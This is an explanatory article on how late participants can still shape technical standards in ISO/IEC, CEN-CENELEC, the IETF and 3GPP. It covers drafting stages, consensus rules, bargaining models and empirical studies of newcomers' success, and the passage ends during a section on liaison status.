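# Can a latecomer shape a technical standard while it is still being developed?

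## How is a technical standard written, and when is a participant late?

A technical standard is a document that sets out the characteristics of a product, process or service precisely enough that someone can check an example against them. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (Barrett, 2024) gives the example of the shipping container, whose standards cover its overall dimensions, the design of its corner fittings and the tests of its structural strength. Wi-Fi, bank cards and the symbols on a car's dashboard also follow standards.

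Committees write technical standards, usually over several years. Standards bodies run these committees and set their procedures. The two largest are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their members are national bodies, one for each country. The experts who draft the standards work for companies, universities, public agencies and, less often, civil society groups.

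Many people with a stake in a standard join after drafting has begun. A latecomer is a person, organisation or country that first takes part after the committee has settled the scope or the main design choices, but before the standard is published. How much a latecomer can still change depends on which questions the committee has already settled, and the procedure largely determines when it settles each one.

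### Why a voluntary document can bind

Most standards are voluntary, but companies follow them anyway. The internet works through what *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) calls "voluntary adherence to open protocols". No law obliges a manufacturer to use those protocols, but a router that uses different ones is close to worthless because it cannot exchange data with other equipment. Buyers can also require a standard in a purchase agreement, and a seller who then departs from it is in breach. Governments can do the same with everything they buy, and Barrett suggests that they include international standards in their procurement requirements.

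The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also gives international standards a special status, as ISO/IEC (2026) note in their joint rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. Signatories agree, with some exceptions, to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. In Europe the obligation is more direct. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) their members normally have to adopt each new European Standard as an identical national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. If a firm ignores a European draft, the resulting standard will therefore normally still become the national standard in its own country.

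Harmonised standards have the closest link to law. A harmonised standard is a European Standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. It is written by CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the three bodies that the European Union (2012) recognises in its standardisation regulation. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who must then show that a product does not conform. A manufacturer can choose not to follow the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance itself in some other way.

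The European Commission also makes two decisions about a harmonised standard outside the committee. Its request sets out which legal requirements the standard should cover, so part of the scope is decided before the experts start drafting, and it reviews the finished text before citing it. For example, CEN-CENELEC gave the standards for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, to a joint committee, JTC 21, which has yet to finish them. ISO and IEC had already published a management system standard for AI in 2023, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not fit the Act and asked for a new standard on quality management.

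### One draft through ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC have worked under a single set of rules since 5 October 2026, replacing the separate supplements each used to keep (ISO, 2026). Suppose a country wants a standard for smoke alarms that send warnings over a network. Under the new rules, the draft can pass through seven stages.

In the optional *preliminary stage*, a committee can register an idea, study it and sketch an outline. Everything about the idea can still change. If it has not become a formal proposal within 24 months, it drops out of the programme.

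At the *proposal stage*, a national body or one of a few other entitled proposers submits a title, a scope and a justification, and the committee's members vote, normally over 12 weeks. They decide whether there will be a standard and what it will cover, such as alarms in homes only or also in offices and hospitals. The proposer also nominates a project leader and must make every effort to supply a first working draft. The proposer therefore often supplies the text that the other participants amend over the next two years.

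Experts in a working group then write the working draft. Most of the architecture takes shape during this *preparatory stage*, including whether each alarm sends its own warning or a central hub sends it. Experts can still replace whole clauses at this point. Widening the scope is harder because the parent committee has to confirm it by a two-thirds majority.

The working group's text next goes to the national bodies on the committee as a committee draft. ISO/IEC describe this *committee stage* as the main one for considering national comments, and technical changes are still normal. The draft can go through several rounds. The stage ends when the committee has resolved the technical issues and the chair judges that there is consensus. A participant who plans to wait for this stage may miss the chance, because the chair can skip it if the experts already agree. A national body outside the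 working group may then see its first full draft at the enquiry.

At the *enquiry stage*, all national bodies receive the complete draft and have 12 weeks to vote on it. They can attach technical comments, which the working group has to address. The group may still change the alarm's test method or correct a requirement that does not work. An approved draft goes straight to publication unless the group has made technical changes, in which case it needs another ballot.

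That ballot is the *approval stage*, a six-week vote on the final draft. National bodies can vote yes, no or abstain, but they cannot make a yes vote conditional on amendments. The text can no longer be changed, except to correct errors introduced during preparation. The office keeps any further comments on file for the next review. The *publication stage* follows within weeks and involves only corrections.

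ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage after 30 months or the approval stage after 36, although a committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months. These deadlines give chairs a good reason not to reopen settled questions.

In standards work, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process that tries to take all views into account. It does not require unanimity. ISO/IEC count opposition as sustained only if the opponents have voiced it at minuted meetings and maintained it, and the committee's leadership decides which interests are important. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but it does not have to succeed. A single letter of protest in the last month is unlikely to count as sustained opposition, however good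 its arguments.

### How three other models differ

The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, divides the work of every standards body into six broad stages, beginning with proposal and drafting. The bodies look alike at that level, but they differ in who may take part, who decides whether there is agreement, and when the text closes to changes.

Before starting a European draft, CEN and CENELEC check whether suitable international work exists or whether ISO or IEC could take the subject on. If so, ISO or IEC can draft the standard while CEN and CENELEC run their own approval process in parallel. A European organisation that waits for a European draft may then find that an ISO working group where it had no seat has already made the main choices.

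Where the work stays in Europe, each country follows it through a mirror committee, a national committee of interested parties. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, this committee decides what the country contributes. The finished draft goes to public enquiry, where each national body opens it to public comment at home for 12 weeks and then votes. Under CEN's procedure, the committee responsible for the draft must decide on each comment, including those from countries that voted in favour. Three partner organisations that represent consumers, environmental groups and trade unions can also submit an opinion. For a harmonised standard, an outside consultant assesses the draft, and the committee cannot skip the final ballot while a negative assessment stands.

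The final ballot, called the formal vote, resembles ISO's approval stage, except that the Technical Board, which supervises the committees, can in exceptional cases allow limited technical changes to prevent a deficient standard. The committee may skip the formal vote if the enquiry was positive and it has accepted no technical changes. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* sets out a plan to make skipping the vote the normal route from the first quarter of 2027, after cutting the vote from eight weeks to four in the last quarter of 2026. Under the plan, a draft will need the vote only if the committee has made technical changes after the enquiry, and CEN-CENELEC reserve the vote for changes that "cannot wait for a future revision". The enquiry will therefore be the last opportunity to influence most drafts, and a committee that wants to publish quickly will have more reason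 to defer late requests to the next edition.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, has no membership. Anyone can participate by joining a working group's public mailing list, reading the current drafts and objecting to them. The IESG, a steering group of senior participants, charters each working group, and the charter limits what the group may work on.

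IETF working groups decide by rough consensus, as judged by a chair, rather than by vote. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposed format, and why, because asking whether everyone is happy with it only produces complaints. The group must then understand each objection and weigh it on technical grounds, but it does not have to accommodate it, so one person cannot stop the work by repeating "no". The number of people on each side does not settle the matter either. A hundred supporters may fall short of rough consensus if five opponents have a technical objection that nobody has answered, and five supporters may have it despite a hundred opponents with no such objection.

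This is, on paper, the most favorable of the four models for a latecomer with a good new argument and no allies. But Resnick wrote the document because IETF groups were, in practice, quite often letting the majority win without considering minority concerns, and the principles it describes are not binding.

The last call is a final period before approval in which the IESG asks the whole IETF for objections. The notice for Resnick's own text, IETF's *Last Call* (2013), invited "substantive comments" by 4 November 2013, and the document appeared the following June. The IESG judges the result, a practice so customary that the group now rewriting the IETF's process rules had left it out of its draft. IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* lists that draft in the working group's own last call in July 2026. The minutes of a meeting that month, from the IETF (2026), record an agreement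 to add the missing point, the kind of small repair a last call most easily produces.

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G. Seven regional and national standards organisations run it, and a company takes part by joining one of them. Companies submit written proposals to add or change text, called contributions, which working groups accept or reject. IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* gives totals for 5G from the analyst firm ABI Research. Huawei had submitted 43,753 contributions and had 15,266 approved, while Ericsson had submitted 36,375 and had 11,601 approved. Even the most active firms thus had roughly two in three contributions rejected. More than 400 companies had taken part, but only a handful were consistently active. The counts are a poor measure of importance, since a correction to one sentence counts the same as a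 new radio technique.

3GPP publishes its specifications in numbered releases and develops each release in layers. It freezes the service requirements first, then the architecture, then the detailed protocols. After a layer is frozen, companies can still correct errors in it, but new functions have to wait for the next release. Waiting is easier here than elsewhere because another release is always in preparation. The specifications become formal standards only when one of the partner organisations adopts them as its own, as IEEE ComSoc points out, but the technical decisions have already been made by then.

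### Late for which decision?

How late a participant is depends more on how much has been decided than on how many months have passed. Someone who joins the smoke alarm project in month 20, while the experts are still arguing about the hub, may have more room to shape the standard than someone who joins a different project in month 4, after the proposer has brought a nearly complete text. ISO's former fast track, which a new adoption process has just replaced, was the extreme case. A finished document from outside entered at the enquiry stage, so everyone except its original drafters was already late for decisions about scope and design on the first day.

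A participant's lateness is better judged by which of four decisions the group has already made: the scope, the architecture, the text and the vote. These decisions close at different points in each model.

| Decision | ISO and IEC | CEN and CENELEC | IETF | 3GPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Acceptance of the proposal | Adoption of the project; for harmonised standards, partly the Commission's request | Working group charter | Freeze of the requirements |
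| Architecture | Working draft and early committee drafts | Drafting before the enquiry | Working group consensus, before last call | Freeze of the architecture |
| Text | Handling of enquiry comments | Handling of enquiry comments | Last call and IESG review | Freeze of the detailed protocols |
| Vote | Final ballot, or the enquiry if there are no technical changes | Formal vote, or the enquiry if the committee skips it | No vote; decision by the IESG | Approval by the 3GPP plenary |

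These boundaries are less strict than they look in a table. A working group sometimes reopens an architectural choice at the enquiry. But by then the choice is a closed issue, which means the group has decided it and will normally reopen it only for new information, supplied by the person who wants it reopened. In the smoke alarm project, a fire service that arrives at the enquiry is late for the scope and the architecture but in good time for the text. It has a fair chance of success if it asks for a louder alarm, but dropping the hub would require the group to redo a year's work.

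People also use "late" for three largely unrelated situations. An organisation can be late to one draft even if it has sat on the committee for decades. It can be late to the standards body, with no experience of the procedure and no colleagues in the working groups, but still be early for a draft that starts next month. Or it can be late to the technology, with few products, patents or engineers in the field, even if it has attended meetings for years.

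China's record in ISO and IEC shows why it helps to distinguish these kinds of lateness. Barrett finds that over a few decades China increased its leadership positions in the two bodies' technical committees five- to 17-fold, depending on the measure, and became the most active participant overall. China came late to the bodies, but its rise does not directly show whether a country can enter a half-finished draft and change its direction, because a country with more chairs and experts can be present when new drafts begin. Barrett also attributes most of the rise to China's growing economy and innovation, which suggests that it was catching up in technology at the same time.

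### Four kinds of influence

Latecomers also want different things, and some are much easier to get than others. The mildest request is to *add text*, such as a definition, a warning, an extra test or an optional feature. The fire service's louder alarm is an example. The group can accept such a proposal without reversing anything it has agreed, so the latecomer's main task is to write wording that fits.

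*Changing a design choice* means replacing something the group has settled, such as the hub. Other clauses depend on that choice, and some participants may have started building products around it. The latecomer has to show that the choice fails in a way the group overlooked, and usually has to offer a workable alternative.

*Delaying* a standard postpones it without changing its content. Objections can lead to another committee draft, a second enquiry or an appeal. In ISO and IEC, two participating countries that disagree with the plan for a committee draft can force a discussion at a meeting. A firm that needs a year to catch up may want the delay itself, while a firm with a technical complaint may use it to bargain. A long enough delay can also end the project under the 36-month limit.

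*Blocking* a draft prevents its publication as a standard. In any of these models, that takes far more than one determined opponent. It takes enough negative votes in ISO, IEC, CEN or CENELEC, or a technical objection that the group cannot answer in the IETF. ISO and IEC can still publish a blocked draft as a technical specification, which has less standing than a full standard. CEN and CENELEC have a similar option after two failed enquiries.

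In bodies that finish a standard with a ballot, the chance to improve the text is the first of these four possibilities to close. During the final vote, a national body can no longer change the smoke alarm standard, even slightly, but it can still vote to reject the whole document. A country that arrives at that point with a small, sensible correction must either let the flaw stand until the next edition or oppose a standard it may otherwise support.

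## What does joining late cost, and how large is the handicap?

Most of the handicap of joining late comes from work that others have already done. Suppose a fire service joins the smoke alarm project after the experts have settled on a central hub. It reasonably objects that no warning will go out if the fire reaches the hub first. But the group may have discussed this in month 8 and added a backup transmitter. In that case, the fire service has told the group nothing new, and the hub remains a closed issue.

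A latecomer therefore has to find out what the group has already heard before it can tell whether its argument is new. It has to read old drafts, minutes and, in the IETF, possibly years of mailing-list messages. Existing participants can skip this because they were there. The extra reading is hard on newcomers, especially where the minutes record a decision without the reasons for it, but a group that repeated its discussions for every new arrival would soon reach the 36-month limit. The fire service would do better with test results, such as those from trial fires in which the hub and its backup both failed within a few minutes.

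### Choices that others have built on

The group may reopen a question because of new evidence, but making the change can still take a lot of work. By month 24, the clauses on message format, battery life and testing all depend on there being a hub. If the group drops it, someone has to rewrite each clause and the experts have to agree on them again, whereas the same proposal might have taken an afternoon in month 6.

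How far a change spreads depends on how the draft is divided up. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, point out that isolating one module of a product protects the other components from the cost of redesign. Much the same is true of a draft standard. Requiring a louder alarm changes one clause and perhaps one test, while a change to the hub affects the whole document.

Companies also start building on a draft before its publication. Farrell and Simcoe describe the resulting conflict with a game in which two firms choose between two designs. Both firms earn more if they choose the same design, and each earns an additional private benefit, D, if that design is the one it prefers. If D is close to zero, the firms can agree at a meeting. As D grows, each pushes harder for its own design, even though both would prefer either standard to none.

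Several things make D larger. A firm with products in use wants to avoid the cost of upgrading them. A firm whose engineers are ahead on one design wants to reach the market first, and a patent holder hopes to collect licence fees. These interests tend to grow while a committee is drafting, because engineers are building prototypes and filing patents. A company that had no strong view about the hub in month 3 may have a factory making hubs by month 24.

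Rivalry also makes people suspicious of late objections. Farrell and Simcoe note that firms may try to block or delay a standard when a rival is well ahead in implementing it, citing the development of Wi-Fi. They add that when technical performance is hard to measure, participants become more sceptical of interested parties' claims about it. If an alarm maker with no hub product arrives in month 24 with safety concerns about hubs, the others will probably question its motives, even if the concerns are sound. The fire service is less open to this suspicion because it sells no alarms.

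### Chairs, procedure and contacts

By the time a latecomer arrives, other people usually hold the important posts. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) explain in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* that a working group's chair judges consensus, coordinates the work and decides whether to accept contributions. Many chairs work for a company with a stake in the outcome, although the standards body expects them to be impartial. A latecomer depends on the chair more than other participants do, because it often needs the chair to use discretion in its favour, such as by giving it time on a full agenda or ruling that its argument is new. The chair may well have presided over the decision the latecomer wants to reopen. In ISO and IEC, the project leader may also be editing a text that came from their own organisation.

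A newcomer cannot quickly take over these posts. Baron and Kanevskaia studied 310,685 records of 43,209 people attending 3GPP and IETF meetings, and 19,022 observations of someone chairing a working group meeting. They found that people became chairs mainly because of their own experience and expertise. Working for a leading company also improved a person's chances at the IETF, where people take part as individuals, but had no significant effect at 3GPP, where they represent companies. Qualcomm and Intel have helped to fund the research centre behind the study. If the finding is right, a company cannot simply buy a chair's post, and its staff may not gain the necessary experience before the draft is finished.

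Unfamiliar rules are a smaller problem, but they still cause mistakes. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) describes two such rules at the IETF. A proposal expires after six months if its authors do not revise it. IETF standards also use capitalised words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY to set how strictly an implementer has to follow each requirement, so a newcomer who writes SHOULD to sound polite weakens the requirement.

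Being unknown is harder to fix than not knowing the rules. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) reports that in the early 2000s the IETF received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each. That is more than 1,800 pages a week, so participants had to choose what to read, and an author's name was one of the few things they could go by. Established participants also meet elsewhere. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2006) tracked firms in 3GPP over time and found that taking part in outside technical consortia significantly increased a firm's contributions. Very active firms may join everything, which would explain some of the correlation. But a latecomer who has missed the working group's meetings has probably missed the consortium meetings too.

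Ernst, Lee and Kwak (2014), in *Standards, innovation, and latecomer economic development*, list the expenses of countries and companies that came late to a technology. The largest are developing the technology and licensing essential patents. Testing and certification are also expensive, and latecomers must pay for membership, travel and sometimes lawsuits, which in the United States can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Standards work takes the time of experienced engineers and, increasingly, lawyers and executives.

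A fire service that wants one clause changed avoids most of those costs. It mainly needs someone who understands alarms and has time to follow a committee for a year or two. But it has to read the history and learn the rules whether it wants to change one clause or forty, so the effort per change is highest for an organisation that takes part only once. A manufacturer with a permanent standards department can spread the same effort over dozens of drafts.

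Some of these disadvantages depend on a country's institutions as well as on the latecomer. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that early information and well-organised national systems largely decide who wins in international standard-setting. If a country's national body tells its alarm makers about a proposal in the first week and helps them agree on a position, they can influence the scope. Competitors in a country with a poorly connected system may not hear of the project until the enquiry stage, even if they were just as willing to take part, and hiring better engineers would not have helped them.

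### Bargaining over delay

A consensus rule gives every serious objector some power to hold up the result. Farrell and Simcoe (2012), in *Choosing the rules for consensus standardization*, model the committee as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the others to give up. The model assumes that participants cannot pay each other off or agree on a substantive compromise, and that each knows more about the quality of its own proposal than the others do. Better proposals tend to win because their sponsors have more reason to hold out, but the waiting delays the standard. Depending on the circumstances, the members might do better to choose a proposal at random on the first day. A neutral outsider who can break a deadlock can improve on both methods, even without knowing anything about the proposals.

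This way of selecting a proposal works only if the participants who can wait longest also have the best proposals. A university group with one year of funding may have the best design and still be the first to leave. A manufacturer with a warehouse full of finished alarms loses sales every month while the standard is delayed, but a firm with no product ready loses little by waiting. A latecomer can therefore have a strong bargaining position for reasons unrelated to the merits of its proposal.

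Farrell (1996) showed in *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* that a war of attrition can be excessively slow, and discussed starting the work earlier as one remedy. This plausibly helps because firms then have less to defend. Farrell and Simcoe find that weaker vested interests shorten the delay and can give participants more reason to improve their proposals. By the same reasoning, a participant who arrives after companies have invested in the draft should meet more resistance than one who made the same request earlier.

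Simcoe's model leaves more room for compromise. Each committee member sponsors one proposal. In every round, all members pay a cost for taking part and get a chance to improve their proposals. The member with the best proposal then offers it to the others, possibly with concessions such as a technical compromise or a cheaper patent licence. If everyone accepts, it becomes the standard. If anyone refuses, the committee goes on to another round. (This unanimity rule exaggerates the power of a single opponent.)

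A member whose own proposal has lost accepts the offer if

*value of the winning proposal + γ × concession ≥ value of waiting for another round*

Here γ (gamma) is the share of a concession's cost that the recipient receives as a benefit. It is 1 if the concession is as good as cash and 0 if it is worthless to the recipient.

Suppose two firms each value another round at 12. The proposed standard is worth 15 to its sponsor and 10 to the other firm, which therefore needs a concession worth 2. If the other firm receives the full value of what the sponsor gives up (γ = 1), the sponsor gives up 2, keeps 13 and settles. If the other firm receives only half (γ = 0.5), the sponsor would have to give up 4 and keep 11, so it prefers to wait. The firms go another round even though the standard would have been worth 25 to them in total, against 24 from waiting. In Simcoe's model, the search for agreement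 takes too long on average only when members care whose proposal wins and concessions also lose some of their value in transfer.

Simcoe does not model late entry, but its effect is fairly easy to infer from the model. The members apply the same quality threshold in every round. If they still disagree in round 10, every proposal so far has fallen short of that threshold, so agreement has to come from a new improvement. A newcomer who takes over one member's seat at that point, and is just as good at producing improvements, would have the same chance of winning as members who have sat through all ten rounds, but a newcomer who arrives after the committee agrees would have no chance.

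So in the model, time alone does not hurt a latecomer until the group decides. Any earlier handicap has to come from differences between the members, which Simcoe leaves out for simplicity. Simcoe suggests that large differences would presumably produce a quick result in favour of whoever has the better technology, more resources or stronger incentives.

One such difference is what a participant can offer in return. Simcoe argues that academic and non-profit participants usually work on only one or two standards, so they cannot support a company on one draft in exchange for its support on another. They also have few patents to trade. In the model, their γ is low. The same is probably true of most organisations that join for a single draft. The fire service can offer its expertise and perhaps a public endorsement, but it cannot promise to support the hub's manufacturer on next year's sprinkler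 standard.

### How newcomers' proposals fare

The most direct statistical evidence comes from 3GPP. *Acceptance of Chinese latecomers' technological contributions in international ICT standardization* (Schott and Schaefer, 2023) used logistic regression to estimate how different factors changed the odds that 3GPP would accept a contribution. Contributions from Chinese latecomers were less likely to be accepted than those from more established organisations in industrialised economies. The gap was statistically significant, which means chance is an unlikely explanation for it, but even a small gap can be significant in a large sample.

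Experience was closely associated with success, and the association did not depend on an organisation's national origin. Schott and Schaefer conclude that Chinese latecomers might not catch up if they move at the same pace as their competitors. If every year of experience helps a Chinese company as much as a European one, a company that starts ten years behind will stay ten years behind. That conclusion could be too pessimistic, since people probably learn less from their twentieth year of attending meetings than from their second.

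Schott and Schaefer also found that Chinese organisations gained more from collaborating with organisations from established regions than those partners gained in return. Experienced partners may improve a proposal or persuade others to read it, but they may also choose to join proposals that would have succeeded anyway. Schott and Schaefer call for more research on what causes the association.

In a related study, Schott and colleagues examined collaboration in 3GPP across the shift from 3G to 4G mobile networks. After the shift, Chinese firms collaborated more with other contributors, particularly in the Asia-Pacific region, and the gap between them and established firms narrowed. Each new generation brings a new set of drafts, so a company that was late for 3G could be on time for 4G. The result is therefore better evidence for preparing early for the next generation than for entering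 the current one late.

Companies can also hire the experience they lack. *Social Capital for Hire?*, a 2010 study by Dokko and Rosenkopf, examined how recruits with committee experience affect a firm's influence in wireless standards committees. According to *Competitiveness through R&D internationalization*, Huawei hired experts in its foreign offices and used their contacts to overcome its outsider position in the global industry. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) adds that Huawei recruited far more people with experience in standards bodies than any other company. It also had the most attendees of any organisation at 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE group that writes the Wi-Fi standards. A recruit who has sat in the relevant working group already knows what has been argued there, which a latecomer would otherwise need months to learn.

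Huawei's results suggest that a company can overcome the handicap if it spends enough. Huawei ranks first in IEEE ComSoc's 5G totals, and 3GPP approved about 35% of Huawei's submissions. An earlier count by the consultancy Strategy Analytics also put Huawei first in total contributions, but Ericsson led in chairs and Nokia in the share approved (*Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia lead in 5G contributions report*, Alleven, 2020). Few other latecomers could afford what Huawei did. According to *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, Chinese participants as a whole still made up a smaller share of working group chairs than of attendees at 3GPP, the IETF and the Wi-Fi group. This gap would be expected if people need to attend for years before they become chairs.

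### Two measurements from the IETF

The IETF publishes its drafts and discussions, so researchers have been able to measure two of the disadvantages of joining late more closely. Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003 and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. A standard took 774 days on average from the first submission to the last revision.

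Some of that time is due to technical difficulty or slow reviewers rather than bargaining. To isolate the effect of bargaining, Simcoe used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a comparison group. These go through the same review, often in the same working group, but the IETF does not endorse them as standards, so companies have less reason to fight over them. These documents took 595 days on average. Simcoe then asked whether the difference in time between the two kinds of document grew when commercial stakes were higher or when the authors had less to trade.

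Simcoe measured commercial stakes by the share of company addresses on each group's mailing list, which he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Companies' share of IETF participants rose from roughly 50% in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. To study authors with little to trade, Simcoe looked at drafts with at least one academic or non-profit author. The estimates below show the extra delay for standards relative to the comparison documents.

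| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point of company participation | Extra days with an academic or non-profit author |
|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | just over 150 |
| Random-effects model, which allows for differences between working groups | 6.7 | 136 (p = 0.06) |
| Documents within the same working group | 5.4 | 92 (not significant) |
| Correction for how documents become standards | 12.3 | 264 (p = 0.12) |

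At 7.8 days per point, the 30-point rise in company participation added about eight months to the time a typical standard took. The effect was strongest in the applications and transport areas, where the technology was changing fastest, and much smaller in older, more settled areas. A latecomer to a commercially important draft may therefore have more time before the group decides, but it will be negotiating with people who have more to lose.

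The figures for academic and non-profit authors are less certain. An extra 150 days would be about a fifth of the average time, but most of the estimates in that column are not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When Simcoe looked within working groups and separated academic from non-profit authors, the academics had a clear delay of 185 days and the non-profit authors had none, though few groups had enough documents by non-profit authors for a good comparison. Simcoe takes the delays as a sign that people from outside the private sector are less able, or less willing, to make concessions. An academic who refuses to compromise on a security flaw, for example, will also slow the draft down. These authors did not necessarily join late, so the figures measure the delay from having little to trade rather than from arriving late.

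Simcoe and Waguespack measured how much a well-known author's name helps a proposal. Between 2000 and 2003, the IETF's staff announced each new proposal in a short email. When they were overloaded, particularly just before meetings, they often replaced some of the authors' names with "et al." Whether a name was omitted had nothing to do with the author's ability or reputation. Simcoe and Waguespack could therefore compare the effect of hiding a high-status author's name (someone who had chaired a working group) with the effect of hiding an ordinary author's name.

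Leaving a chair's name out of the announcement of a proposal reduced the chance of publication more than leaving out an ordinary author's name did. By one estimate, the name explained up to two-thirds of the advantage of having a high-status author. That effect is surprisingly large, because anyone could find the missing name on the first page of the proposal. The main reason seems to be attention. When the announcement showed the name, proposals by high-status authors received more discussion and more revisions, and the extra discussion probably helped the authors improve them.

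A familiar name made no difference for proposals that a working group had in effect commissioned, which the group was going to read anyway. A latecomer's proposal is more likely to arrive uninvited, and a familiar name helps uninvited proposals most.

Newcomers in all of these studies may do worse partly because they write weaker proposals. But if quality explained the whole advantage of high-status authors, hiding their names in an email should have made no difference in the experiment, and it did. Names may still be a sensible guide to quality. Simcoe and Waguespack checked whether the IETF had held well-known authors to a lower standard, which should have made their published documents less useful. They found little sign of this. Patents and journal articles cited documents by well-known and lesser-known authors about equally, and other IETF documents cited the well-known authors more.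 The researchers tentatively conclude that a name conveys information about a proposal's expected quality. Readers may thus be right on average to favour names they know, and still overlook an excellent proposal from an unknown author.

### How much of the gap is due to lateness?

Almost all of this evidence concerns people who are new to a standards body or have low status in it, rather than people who join a particular draft late. A Chinese company in Schott and Schaefer's data may have attended the first meeting on the feature it wanted to change. The acceptance gap at 3GPP therefore mainly reflects inexperience, a lack of contacts and perhaps prejudice. It is little help in measuring the effect of closed issues or dependent design choices, which would also hold back an experienced Ericsson engineer who joined a working group in its final months.

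Selection may also explain part of the gap. China's government encourages its companies to take part in international standards work, as *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* describes, and this might lead them to submit more proposals of lower average quality. Klotz (2023), in *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation*, counted almost 50,000 contributions to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, between 2000 and 2022, and found Huawei, ZTE and the three big Chinese network operators especially active, though the count does not measure the quality of their submissions. Selection may also explain some of the link between experience and success, because companies whose early proposals fail may stop attending, so the experienced companies are partly those that were good at it from the start.

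The outcome is hard to measure. Qualcomm (2022) says that 3GPP working groups often just "note" a contribution even when they accept the ideas in it. A study that counts only formal approvals would record such a contribution as a failure. Qualcomm has an interest in this argument, since it was responding to rankings of companies by approved contributions, but its point about procedure is plausible. The error would exaggerate the newcomers' handicap if groups tend to take a newcomer's idea and approve it in an established company's wording, but it would distort the comparison less if they treat everyone's contributions this way.

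Qualcomm also provides some of the little evidence available on arriving late to a draft. It reports that only a small subset of the change requests companies submit after 3GPP freezes a release introduce innovations. This applies to experienced companies as well as newcomers, so it reflects the stage of the draft and the rules of the freeze rather than how new a company is.

A better test would compare how early and late proposals from the same organisations fared in the same draft, counting corrections separately from design changes. It would still miss people who saw a nearly finished draft, decided they had no chance and submitted nothing. If many latecomers give up this way, those who do submit will tend to have the strongest cases, and their success rate will make late entry look easier than it is.

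## Which routes into a draft remain open to a latecomer?

A latecomer can usually influence a draft until the last ballot closes, but the later it starts, the less it can change. In ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC, almost every route goes through a national body. The fire service should therefore first contact its own country's standards organisation, which can tell it what stage the smoke alarm draft has reached and who is following it. Only a few organisations can deal with the international or European committee directly. In the IETF, a newcomer can write directly to the working group's mailing list.

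### Joining the working group

An outsider normally gets a seat in a working group by joining their country's mirror committee and persuading the national body to appoint them as an expert. Countries can join an ISO/IEC committee as participating members, which must vote and contribute and can appoint experts to working groups, or as observers, which can attend meetings and comment. A national body can change its status at any time, so a country that has taken no part in work on a smoke alarm standard for two years can still become a participating member and send an expert.

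When a committee sets up a working group, it gives its members six weeks to name their experts. The rules on working groups don't prevent a later appointment, but the committee can limit the number of experts per country, and others from the latecomer's country may already have taken all the places. Attending as a guest may be quicker. The convenor, who runs the working group, can invite an outsider with relevant expertise to up to two meetings. That would give the fire service time to present its trial fires, but probably not to take part until the argument about them is settled.

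An expert can propose changes to anything the group still considers open. The group usually works through comments national bodies send in at later stages too, so joining can be worthwhile even when the text looks finished.

The main burden is the time it takes to prepare for meetings and attend them. Proposals are normally due three weeks before a meeting, and the group can take up a later paper only if all the experts present agree, so a single opponent can postpone it. Experts who stop taking part can lose their place in the group, and their national body then cannot reappoint them to it for a year. Funding is occasionally available. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported a call to fund experts working in JTC 21.

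ISO/IEC do not require a working group to answer each expert's proposal in writing, although committees must answer comments that way at later stages. The minutes are due within four weeks of the meeting, and a newcomer should check that they record both the objection and the reason for the decision. Without that record, the newcomer will find it hard to show later that the opposition was sustained.

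CEN-CENELEC also restrict their working groups to experts appointed by national bodies or recognised observer organisations. From the first quarter of 2027, they will let a working group start drafting while members are still voting on whether to accept the project, so anyone who waits for approval may find that a first text already exists.

### Doing work that the group needs

Working groups are often short of people to do the writing and testing, so a latecomer can gain influence by offering to help, for example by editing the draft. An ISO or IEC committee can appoint a project editor from the group's members, but the editor has to follow the group's instructions. CEN-CENELEC's editing committees have even less freedom, since they check the language and may not reopen technical discussions. Editors mostly influence the wording of ideas the group has agreed on but not yet settled how to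 express.

A latecomer can usually shape more of the standard by drafting a missing part. Suppose the smoke alarm group has agreed that alarms must work in long corridors, but nobody has written a test for this. If the fire service supplies one, the others will probably amend its text rather than start again. The new part has to fit within the agreed scope. If it needs more time than the rest, the committee can split the project into separate documents.

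The fire service could offer to organise the tests as well. ISO/IEC do not count the time laboratories spend on comparative testing towards a project's 36-month limit, so the committee can pause the project until the results arrive. This removes a common reason for refusing to look into a late concern.

Offering to write missing text takes more work than any other route, and the group can still decline the offer or rewrite the draft. But a group that must fill a gap before its deadline has good reason to accept, even from someone it doesn't know.

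### Liaison and observer status

Some organisations can reach a committee through a liaison instead of a mirror committee. A liaison is a formal link that lets an outside organisation follow a committee's work and comment on it, but not vote. ISO/IEC have three categories of liaison. Category A organisations work with the whole committee, can appoint experts who may lead projects, and can propose new standards. Category B gives intergovernmental organisations access to documents. Category C covers a single working group, and its representatives cannot lead the group or a project.

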